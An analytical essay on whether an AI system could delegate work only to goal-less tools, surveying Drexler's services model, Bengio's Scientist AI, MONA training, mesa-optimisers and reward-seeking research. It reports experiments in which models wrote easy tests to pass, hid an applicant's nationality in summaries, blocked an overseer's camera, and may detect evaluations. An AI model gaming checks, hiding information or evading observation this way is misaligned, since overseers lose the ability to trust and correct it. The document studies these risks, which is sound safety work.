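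Restarting is probably the most dependable of these limits, because it doesn't require guessing what the system has worked out. Metering is weaker because, as Drexler admits, it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from scraps of everyday knowledge. He also grants that someone could assemble safe components into a dangerous system, and that planning is a continuum that includes both circuit design and strategy. So a merged AI couldn't keep a tool's work narrow just by calling it "design". Designing a pump is clearly a task, but designing a mining company's dealings with its rivals is much closer to strategy.

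Drexler had human users in mind. A merged AI might be much better than they are at inspecting the inner workings of its tools, and it could then treat these limits as a second line of defence. But it would also want tools for jobs such as predicting what a rival will do, and it can't withhold information about politics from those tools.

### Why a narrow task can use broad knowledge

Drexler argues that a tool for such jobs can know a great deal and still do only one thing. His example is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry, history and why people say what they say, so developers have strong reason to give a translation system as much knowledge as they can. However much the system knows, its task is still to take in one string of text and return another.

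Translation systems of the time had already learned something about meaning as well as about matching words, though they still only translated. Google trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, using no more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than its single-pair model, and the results were reasonably close to those of the best single-pair systems. Researchers found that in the internal representations of such multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning clustered together whatever language they were in.

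The training data, the scoring and the limits on computing together set the scope of the translation task, so nobody had to define translation formally either. An orchestrator likewise wouldn't have to write a perfect definition of every job. But much of the specification would then be in the training data, where a gap is harder to spot than in a written contract.

Translation is a favourable example because a developer can compare each sentence with a good human version straight away, without asking what the reader did next. A tool that proposes where to dig a mine is harder to train, since how good its answer is depends on what happens over many years. Drexler expected many other tasks to resemble translation but didn't say how many. The example shows that broad knowledge doesn't by itself turn a task into a goal, but it is weaker evidence about work that people can judge only by its long-term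 results.

### Advice that gains nothing by persuading

A tool that returns a plan with reasons has many more opportunities to persuade people than one that returns a parts list. Drexler's rule for tools that return such plans is to optimise the outcome *given that the client follows the advice*, not the outcome of giving the advice.

Say that plan A would be worth 100 and the orchestrator would adopt it with probability 0.3. Plan B would be worth 60 and the orchestrator would adopt it with probability 0.9. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If the developer trains the adviser on results, each plan's score is its value multiplied by its chance of adoption:

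A: 0.3 × 100 = 30
B: 0.9 × 60 = 54

The adviser recommends B. Under Drexler's rule the scores are simply 100 and 60, so it recommends A.

Preferring B isn't sinister, and a tactful human adviser might do the same. But training on results also rewards anything else that raises the chance of adoption. If leaving out A's risks would raise that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, A's score would rise from 30 to 80 although the plan is no better. Under the conditional rule the score stays at 100, so the adviser gains nothing by leaving out the risks. Drexler's reason is that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is. He also suggests that advisers return several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose.

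This rule seems at least as useful to a merged AI as to a human client. A merged AI would be harder to fool than a person and could demand bare figures with no prose, but it might also apply much the same decision procedure to millions of proposals. That would give the training process a huge and consistent record of what the AI accepts. A tool trained on results could then become very good at exploiting any weakness in the procedure.

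The rule isn't easy to apply, though. Suppose the orchestrator adopts plan A only at mines with solid rock, where it is worth 100, and it would be worth 40 elsewhere. The records will show an average of 100, so an adviser that learns from them will recommend A at mines where it works badly. To follow the rule properly, the developer has to estimate what would happen if the orchestrator adopted the plan at the particular mine being considered, either by simulation or by having the orchestrator occasionally adopt plans at random.

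The choice of which tools to keep can also bring back an incentive to persuade. Drexler warned that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful. Something similar could happen inside a merged AI. If the orchestrator keeps the advisers whose plans it adopts most often, it rewards them for being persuasive, even if it scores each plan by the conditional rule.

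The rule also doesn't improve the plans themselves. A plan valued at 100 because it ignores the river beside the mine still scores 100. Drexler relies on good options and good assessments to address that problem, so the orchestrator still has to check both.

### Narrow calls to a general model

Much of this design assumes specialists, each trained separately and with limited knowledge. Developers have since found it cheaper to train one large general model, usually called a foundation model, and adapt it to each job. Suppose a separate specialist costs 50 to train, while a general model costs 1,000 plus 1 for each job. The general model is cheaper from the 21st job onwards, and a merged AI would have thousands of jobs to hand out.

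Today's narrow tool is often a general model with a narrow prompt. The same model can translate a contract, write code and propose a pump. The caller narrows the task by specifying what the model should do, what data it gets, what it may use and when it has to stop, but the model's abilities remain just as broad.

Drexler's approach has changed considerably since 2015, when one of the main ways to make a component safe was to control what it knew. In an essay on open agencies, he writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. In the 2025 essay, systems likewise carry out tasks with limits on their authority and resources, but not on their capability.

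Some of the older limits survive this change better than others. Restarting still works, because a developer can freeze a general model and begin every call with an empty context. The orchestrator still controls what goes in the prompt, but it can't keep the model ignorant of politics, because the model learned about politics in training. Extra training on one job makes a general model more focused but doesn't reliably remove its other abilities. Size limits may return because smaller models cost less to run. A merged AI that makes a billion calls a day to a translation tool would have reason to use the smallest model that translates well enough, and shrinking the model may remove some of its unrelated abilities.

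The prompt can also mention a goal without delegating it. In the open-agency design, goals are prompts to generative models, which return a variety of plans, and the client discards most of them. "Write five plans for keeping the mine dry, in at most ten pages" is still a task, because the goal is part of the input and the model has finished once it has written the plans. A narrow prompt can't settle whether training has left the model with goals of its own.

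Using one general model for everything also weakens the checks. Drexler relied on varied proposers and critics, and listed similarity between systems, such as a shared history, among the conditions that make collusion easier. Even without collusion, similar systems tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose 2% of pump designs have a serious flaw. If an unrelated checker misses one flaw in ten, 0.2% of all designs are flawed and get through. A checker that is the same model with a different prompt may have the same blind spots. If it misses six flaws in ten, the figure rises to 1.2%. A merged AI would therefore have a reason to use at least two general models with different training, or to rely more on checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, like the one on the pump's power.

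The most readily available general model would be the merged AI itself, but a copy run with a narrow prompt would still have the compromise goal, so it would be a loyal copy at best, not a tool. To delegate only to tools, the merged AI would need another general model that is broadly competent and has no goal, perhaps one that its founders saved before they trained the compromise goal into the system.

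## Whether goals arise anyway, in a tool or in the assembled system

Training may give a model a goal even if its developer meant it to be only a tool, and a model without goals can still return a plan that contains some. The tools also need a coordinator, which could acquire a goal of its own.

### A causal test for agency

A tool doesn't choose its outputs for their effects, but it is hard to tell whether a trained network meets that condition. In their 2022 paper *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a causal test, under which a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently.

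One of their examples is a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat that is already installed will carry on as before. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same goes for most products of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The training process adapts to the world, but the finished system usually stays the same until someone retrains it.

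The answer therefore depends on whether the test includes the training, and for a merged AI it should. For example, the orchestrator might keep a pump-design tool because its alarming safety notes led to more maintenance and more ore. If the orchestrator had ignored such notes, it would have kept a different tool. A tool scored only in a simulator would have come out the same whatever the orchestrator did with its designs. If real pumps worked differently, the orchestrator would presumably correct the simulator and get a different tool, but then the orchestrator does the adapting, and it is supposed to be an agent.

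Trained language models make the test harder to apply, because they can adapt to information in the prompt without retraining. But a merged AI can use this ability to run the test. It could send a tool the same pump specification 2,000 times, half the time saying that a factory will build the top design without further checks and half the time saying that nobody will build anything. If the designs differ systematically between the two groups, the tool is probably taking their effects into account. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it ignores those effects, since some models can detect an evaluation and change what they do.

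### Optimisers that nobody designed

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how a model could acquire a goal by accident. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may itself run a search, comparing possible outputs and picking one by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its internal standard may differ from the score used in training.

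A mismatch of this sort can go unnoticed for a long time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told from the score that the program wasn't pursuing the coin itself. This program may not have searched for anything internally, but the same mismatch could arise in one that did.

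A tool can search internally. A program that compares thousands of impeller designs before it answers is still a tool, unless it chooses among them based on what will happen after it answers, such as whether the orchestrator will call it again.

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers to be more likely when training covers a wide variety of environments, because one general search procedure can then replace many separate habits. They suggested that keeping tasks narrow might help, and mentioned Drexler's services as a way to do this.

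In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the same danger as the problem of subsystem alignment, which is how a system can avoid having parts that work against it or against each other. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world needs money, so it creates a subagent that wants only money. The subagent then proposes plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world for a little more profit. The tool-only restriction forbids creating that subagent on purpose, but Demski and Garrabrant add that one can also appear by accident whenever a system searches a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents. Training a large neural network is a search of that kind, so a merged AI could obey the restriction and still end up with a subagent.

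### Why varied training favours reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to predict which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen. One that worries them is reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of the task's purpose. A model that designs pumps this way isn't a tool, because it chooses designs for their effect on its score.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics. Let *p* be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, and let L = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of that behaviour. Let *g* be how far its rewards sit above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations. In the simplest equation of this type, with *k* as a constant for the training method,

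L after t batches = L at the start + k · g · t

If k · g = 0.05, a behaviour that starts in 1 attempt in 1,000 will reach half of all attempts after about 138 batches. A behaviour that starts a thousand times rarer, in 1 attempt in a million, will take only twice as long, about 276 batches. The developers of Beam fitted the constant on a single run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Using the same constant and measurements taken before training, they could also predict whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions.

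Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. It sorts a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on a skill specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. A trick for shaping impellers won't help with translating contracts, whereas working out what the grader checks may help with both. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking gets useful practice from all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very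 rare and still take over if the training is varied enough. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, since the toy model makes several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at the task-specific skill doesn't improve reward-seeking.

This is fairly good news for a tool trained on one job, but in the toy model reward-seeking can still win in a single environment. Reward-seeking may score better from the start while the local skill improves slowly, or it may start level with the local skill and improve much faster. A bug in the pump simulator could give reward-seeking an early lead, because a tool that looks for exploits would immediately outscore one that learns about pumps. The developer of a narrow tool therefore still has to make the test hard to game.

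The risk that a tool has goals is greater if a merged AI saves money by sending narrow prompts to a general model. Even if the prompt concerns only pumps, the model has had about the most varied training there is. Making the model smaller might not help either. A commenter under *Physics of RL* argued that skill takes resources, so a model should end up reward-seeking if that one habit performs as well as many local skills with fewer resources. If so, compressing a model that does a single job should tend to remove reward-seeking, while compressing one that does thousands of jobs could encourage it.

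The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reward-seeking but doesn't always, so a merged AI would have to test each general model it planned to use.

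### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Most of these results concern models trained by rewarding them for what they achieved. The most detailed proposal for avoiding this kind of training comes from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. The proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to do only the first.

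Its core is a Predictor, *Q*, that answers questions of the form "how probable is *y*, given *x*?" Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior P₀ and taking account of a fixed dataset Dₙ:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Software converts most of the dataset's text into records of who said what, so "the mine is safe" becomes "the manager said in March that the mine is safe." The Predictor separately assigns a probability to the mine actually being safe. This is supposed to stop the Predictor from imitating people. Human writing is full of ambition and the wish to survive, and a system that learns to continue such writing may pick up the same drives. The Predictor would instead treat those drives as facts about the writers that need explaining. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements,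 such as "the ventilation failed in February", and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

The training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects or wants to happen, once its answers are in use. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes choosing between saved versions by how accurate they were after deployment, although that looks harmless.

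Suppose a merged AI trades copper using a tool's price forecasts. One version of the tool forecasts honestly and has an average error of 8%. Another tends to forecast a calm market, which leads the merged AI to trade less and makes the market calmer, so the tool's average error is only 2%. If the developer keeps the second version because it is more accurate, training has selected it for changing the market, even though the developer measured only accuracy.

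Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and swaps only futures that the prior can't tell apart. A training objective *J* is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ

If two futures are equally likely under the prior and *J* gives a better score to Predictors that bring about the first, swapping the labels changes the score and breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't prevent all steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves randomly left or right, and the Predictor's forecasts can change the odds. A Predictor that obeys the mirror symmetry between left and right can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer the number towards 0, because mirroring leaves 0 in place.

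The rule doesn't stop the Predictor from forecasting the consequences of its own answers, and it lets developers add later observations to the dataset for a future training run. A merged AI could therefore still train its next tool on records of how its pumps wore out.

### Where the agency goes

In Scientist AI, any agency the system needs goes into a scaffold, which is auditable code that calls the Predictor and controls how its answers are used. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how much releasing it, rather than giving no answer, would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

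The scaffold also deals with predictions that make themselves true. Say the orchestrator asks how likely the northern mine is to close this year. If the answer is 10%, it will go on investing, and the chance of closure really will be 10%. If the answer is 90%, it will stop investing, and the chance will be 90%. Both answers are honest. In symbols, each is a value *q* for which

q = Q(closure | the scaffold releases the answer q)

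A Predictor that picked between the answers would be deciding what happens to the mine. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria, such as which answer carries less risk of harm. Such cases would come up constantly in a merged AI, because its orchestrator acts on so many of the forecasts it requests. The orchestrator would have to notice these cases and use the compromise goal to decide them.

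The orchestrator is thus in roughly the scaffold's position, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor may be an agent even though the Predictor isn't. Their design therefore closely matches the tool-only restriction. They concede that a definition of harm good enough to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. A merged AI has an advantage here, because its founders have to write down a compromise goal anyway. If they wrote it well, the guardrail could check for large losses by that goal.

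### How much the safety bound proves

Training is partly random and might produce a bad Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

Training loss measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal posterior. If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by training loss, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins. *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a billion.

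The proof takes only a few lines, and according to the paper, the theorem is just algebra once its main assumption is granted. So the main question is whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but it may make *R* look smaller than it is. One false belief, such as that lonely people benefit from cutting off their friends, could cause thousands of these mistakes at once.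 A belief like that would also increase the loss, but *R* has to be small in every band, including the one that contains such Predictors.

*C* should be small because consequence-invariant training gives the optimiser no signal towards dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that training rewards. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement. The paper suggests looking for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare there, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

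There are three further assumptions. The prior and the dataset must be neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to produce a harmful posterior. The ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to harm. And the Predictor must learn from the specially formatted data without starting from an existing language model. The paper lists requirements for the data-formatting software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

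Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing a sound Predictor. They also acknowledge that it doesn't show that the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. Nor does it fully solve the problem of extracting a model's knowledge, since some knowledge in a network may never appear in statements that the Explainer can produce.

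Two of the omissions matter especially for a merged AI. The guarantee applies to a single Predictor. A merged AI would run thousands, and the paper leaves open whether the guarantee holds when several interact. The guardrail also relies on no answer being the safe choice. If the orchestrator is running a power grid and a storm has just brought down a line, getting no answer could cause a blackout. Someone would have to work out a safe fallback for each situation in advance.

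### Training that looks one step ahead

LawZero's rule would exclude much useful training. A less drastic approach keeps reinforcement learning but limits how far ahead it optimizes. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a job strengthens every earlier step that led to it. In MONA, each step is reinforced only by its own immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how good that step looks for the future.

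In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. With ordinary training, the reward depended on whether the software passed the model's own tests, and the model learned to write tests that were too easy. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests before anyone knew whether the software would pass them, so writing easy tests no longer earned the model more reward.

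Suppose, for example, the software passes careful tests 60% of the time and trivial tests 100% of the time. Ordinary training gives the first step a reward of 0.6 for careful tests and 1.0 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. If the overseer rates careful tests at 0.9 and trivial ones at 0.1, MONA favours careful tests. The only way to raise the second step's reward is then to write better software.

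Another experiment had a model summarise loan applications and then decide on them, with a final reward biased by the applicant's nationality. The summary wasn't supposed to pass the nationality on. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide it in the summary anyway, and MONA prevented this. In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The agent given ordinary training blocked the camera and then pushed in more boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent did the job as intended.

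These experiments are small, and in each one the researchers knew which trick to look for. They suggest that a system can learn a multi-step scheme without anyone asking for one, because rewards for later steps reinforce earlier ones. That supports scoring each tool call by itself. This method should also work better with a merged AI as the overseer than with a person, since a merged AI could judge far more steps and see further ahead. The method offers little protection against tricks that earn a reward within a single step.

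Short-horizon training might also produce long-term aims by accident. In the discussion under *behaviorist rl reward functions lead to scheming*, a defender of MONA argued that training should instil sneaky, power-seeking behaviour only if it pays off within the training horizon, which is currently short. The other side replied that a setup that seems sure to produce only short-term desires may also produce long-term ones. The defender accepted that this might happen but did not think it meant the approach was doomed.

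### Plans that turn a tool into an agent

Suppose all of this works and the merged AI has a planning tool with no goals. The tool still has to return a plan, and Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent. A good plan makes efficient use of all the user's resources, including the tool itself, which is smart and perhaps able to improve. For almost any goal, a plan that puts the tool in charge would therefore score well. This needn't be explicit in the plan. A complicated plan could put the tool in charge as a side effect, include copying the tool's software into an agent, or lead the user to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

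One commenter objected that a person could tell the tool to do some finite thing and stop. A tool that created an agent to make paperclips would disobey the instruction, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" only ends the planning, so the tool can obey it fully and still leave behind a plan that creates an agent.

Another commenter described a plan that is bad for a more ordinary reason. A machine has two modules, each for a different type of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay and counts the money towards the cost. The next day the owner has a problem that requires the second module. The machine was not trying to harm anyone, and nobody had told it that the module would be needed.

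Drexler's rule for advisers gives no protection here, because adopting a plan to create an agent may really be worth a lot, at least by the tool's measure.

Armstrong was thinking of human users, who would gain a great deal from handing their affairs to something smarter. A merged AI would gain less, because it is already an agent, is probably at least as capable as its planning tools, and can carry out a plan itself. It would also know to reject any plan that creates a subagent, because the tool-only restriction forbids it, but such a plan can be hard to recognise. For example, "Install a controller that adjusts the pumps to keep the water low" could describe a float switch or a system that works out for itself how to get more electricity. The orchestrator would have to apply something like the causal test to every system a plan proposes to build.

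### A planner and an executor

Rohin Shah and Wei Dai discussed a similar problem in a 2019 debate about CAIS. Shah suggested dividing any long job between two services. A plan maker thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan executor takes a plan in progress and performs the next step. Each is bounded, but together they can do almost anything. Shah thought the pair wouldn't have convergent instrumental subgoals, intermediate aims that help with nearly any goal, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.

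If somebody asks the plan maker for a cure for cancer, it could return a plan that kills everyone and deceives the people who might have intervened. Dai saw nothing in the one-hour limit to prevent this. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry might remove the part of the plan maker that makes its plans suitable for human readers and train it to write plans for machines to carry out directly.

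Shah agreed that the original claim was wrong. The dangerous subgoals remained, but had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan. Shah felt that this made them easier to deal with, but at first couldn't say why. Shah later gave a better reason, that people can inspect a plan passed between two services. If a single opaque agent does both the planning and the acting, there may be no separate plan to inspect, and the agent may resist attempts to change its goal.

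Dai's reckless shortcut is the normal way of working for a merged AI. Its plans are meant for machines from the start, so its safety depends on how well the orchestrator reviews them. The orchestrator should understand them much better than a person would, and it can test each one in simulation. But it would object to different things than a person would. Gathering resources or misleading a rival might serve the compromise goal very well, and then the orchestrator would have no reason to remove those steps. It would object to subgoals that help the plan but harm the goal. For example, a plan to keep a mine dry might include taking over the local power supply in its fortieth step, and an executor that sees only one step at a time can't tell that a hospital needs the electricity more. The orchestrator therefore has to judge the whole plan before it sends out any steps, and again if circumstances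 change partway through.

### The part that coordinates the rest

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, worried about a different part of CAIS, the service that has to allocate work to the others. Even if every ordinary service is narrow, this one would need to understand the whole operation and pursue long-term results, and it might become the general agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

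Drexler's reply to worries of this kind is that a system of services isn't a single agent, even when each of its members is rational. Rational agents with different aims don't add up to one big rational agent. Say that three services vote on whether to repair a mine, expand it or close it, and they rank the options like this:

- service 1: repair, expand, close
- service 2: expand, close, repair
- service 3: close, repair, expand

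Two of the three prefer repairing to expanding, two prefer expanding to closing, and two prefer closing to repairing. The group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can describe them.

Drexler is right about systems that decide by voting, but Ngo's overseer would end the voting. If one service assigns the tasks, the system can be as consistent as that service. Training can have the same effect. A commenter in the discussion between Shah and Dai pointed out that if developers trained a whole network of services together on a final result, the network could be equivalent to an agent that maximises utility, while still looking like a set of separate services.

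Drexler saw the lack of an overall goal as a safety feature. In a merged AI it would be a fault, because the founders built the system to pursue one goal consistently. Its orchestrator is, by design, the overseer Ngo describes. So the warning sign would be a coordinating layer that pursues something other than the compromise goal, not goal-directed behaviour at the top in itself.

Such a layer could easily form just below the top. A merged AI with thousands of tools would probably use a scheduler to share out computing time, and it might train the scheduler to maximise the number of finished tasks. Suppose 1,000 processor-hours are enough for either 500 routine reports, together worth 5 units to the compromise goal, or one flood simulation, worth 80. The scheduler would choose the reports, because they count as 500 tasks. If its training also rewards it for results over many rounds, it may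 learn to favour tools that break their work into tiny tasks, and eventually to steer the orchestrator towards projects made up of such tasks. It would then be a subagent with a goal of its own, even though every tool it managed was still a tool.

The causal test can't find this problem on its own, because a faithful scheduler and an unfaithful one would both adapt if their decisions had different effects. The merged AI also needs to know what the scheduler adapts towards. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests a way to find out. The merged AI could tell copies of the scheduler that the compromise goal favours one allocation and the scoring system another, then swap the allocations and see whether the decisions follow the goal or the scoring system. It would have to repeat the test after each round of retraining, and for every other layer that allocates work, selects tools or builds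 new ones.

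## How much capability the restriction costs

Even if its tools have no goals and its schedulers are faithful, a merged AI that delegates only tasks may get less done than one that hands whole projects to agents. In a fair comparison, both systems have the same models and computing power and differ only in what they delegate. The comparison also excludes the time that tools spend waiting for the centre, which is a separate drawback.

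### An agent can do whatever a tool can

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so an agent can match any tool by only answering questions, and can do better when acting helps.

The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting is pointless and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. A drone that spends an hour trying out flight patterns before a ten-minute survey fails the second requirement. The proof also concerns only what an agent *could* achieve. A subagent with more options has more ways to pursue the wrong goal, so a merged AI would have to subtract any agency costs from the gain.

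Gwern also explains why acting is so often useful. Some observations are worth far more than others, and a system that chooses what to observe can go straight to the valuable ones. Say that a tunnel is 1,000 metres long and that the rock changes from solid to loose somewhere along it. A test hole shows which kind of rock is at that spot. A surveyor who has to choose every hole in advance needs about 1,000 of them, one per metre, to locate the change to within a metre. A surveyor who sees each result before choosing the next hole can start in the middle and halve the remaining stretch each time. That takes 10 holes, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To locate the change to within a centimetre, the first surveyor needs about 100,000 holes and the second needs 17. If ε is the acceptable error as a share of the tunnel's length, the numbers of holes are roughly

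chosen in advance: 1/ε
chosen one at a time: log₂(1/ε)

Gwern gives the same two rates for a toy problem in active learning, in which a model picks the examples it learns from. Savings this large require a simple question and clean answers. For noisier measurements, Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more over spreading the measurements evenly.

Sometimes a fixed dataset contains nothing worth learning. If a robot arm moves at random, it will probably never grip anything, so a tool can't learn to grip from a record of the arm's movements. Gwern's other example is the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves. That made it about as good as a professional, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

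Much of this is compatible with the tool-only restriction, because Gwern's idea of a tool is narrower than the one used here. Gwern's tool learns from a fixed dataset and takes no actions, and Gwern counts even small internal choices as actions, such as which part of a picture to examine closely or how long to keep computing. Under the definition used here, a tool can make those choices within a single call, and it can learn by trial and error in a simulator as long as this doesn't give it a goal. It can't make the choices between calls, such as which experiment to run next or which data to collect. In the tunnel, the orchestrator could make those choices with one line of arithmetic.

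One of Gwern's examples does show a gain that the restriction would rule out. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The project's lead author called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said that the new system could lead users "toward a different state". By the definition used here, a recommender that picks videos for their later effects is an agent. A merged AI could recover some of the gain by having a tool forecast those effects and letting the orchestrator choose the videos. But the orchestrator would have to make that choice, or write a rule for it, every time someone opened the page.

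### Work that is hard to divide

Richard Ngo's main objection to CAIS was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo drew evidence from writing a critique of Drexler's ideas, which meant keeping in mind an overall impression formed from conversations and essays, and revising it along the way. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo also expected developers who insisted on parts with clear, separate jobs to lose to developers who let training find the internal structure, because people aren't clever enough to work out how the best systems should be organised.

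General models have since weakened this half of the dilemma. One model can read the essays and write the critique in a single call, so nobody has to divide the work. It can also take on a new job without retraining, which Ngo thought would favour a unified system. But a merged AI that relies on such models faces the other half of the dilemma, because they are powerful and their varied training may have made them reward-seeking. The merged AI would be better than people at finding good ways to divide work, so Ngo's point about human limits applies less to it.

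The hardest case is work that is both long and hard to divide. Suppose a mine keeps flooding, and it takes three years to find out why because each discovery changes what the investigators think the problem is. No single call can cover the whole investigation, so the orchestrator has to pass notes from each call to the next, and notes leave things out. If each handover preserves 95% of what matters and nothing lost is recovered, 36% is left after 20 handovers. At 99% per handover, 82% is left. The loss of capability therefore depends heavily on how good the notes are and how much of the whole investigation the orchestrator can keep track of itself.

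### Long projects and persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) argued that long projects need something that behaves as if it wants the result. He said that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. Soares uses "wanting" only to describe behaviour, meaning that a system keeps turning back towards an outcome whatever obstacles it meets. Long projects are full of surprises, so a system that finishes them must be good at getting back on course.

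In an earlier comment quoted in the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argued that it would be impractical for a tool to avoid this by writing the whole plan in advance, because the plan would need a branch for every possible surprise. If a project has 30 experiments with three possible results each, there are 3³⁰ combinations of results, or about 206 trillion. A scientist who sees the results as they come in has to deal with only 30 of them. Some results would also require new concepts, and the planner would have to work these out even for results that never happen. Soares compared this to asking a chess program for all its moves before the game starts.

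*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly claims that longer tasks require more initiative from an AI. It adds that METR, an evaluation organisation, has measured exponential growth in the length of the tasks AIs can complete.

There is a little evidence that more persistent AI agents do better on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compares agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. One test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These results are preliminary, and the correlations may only reflect that better models do better on most tests. An agent could also adapt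 well within a task and have no interest in what happens afterwards.

Paul Christiano objected to Soares on roughly these grounds. A system may be very good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. To test whether it wants X, someone could ask it about Y instead and see whether it still pursues X. If a planning tool is equally good at planning how to drain a mine and how to flood it, its skill at planning drainage is no evidence that it wants mines dry. Christiano expected the more worrying kind of wanting to come from varied training, whether or not the tasks are long.

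Christiano's distinction is especially useful for a merged AI. Soares is probably right that something has to keep steering a long project towards its result, but in a merged AI the orchestrator can do this. Soares's argument therefore doesn't rule out the tool-only restriction, though it does mean that the orchestrator has to steer every long project at once.

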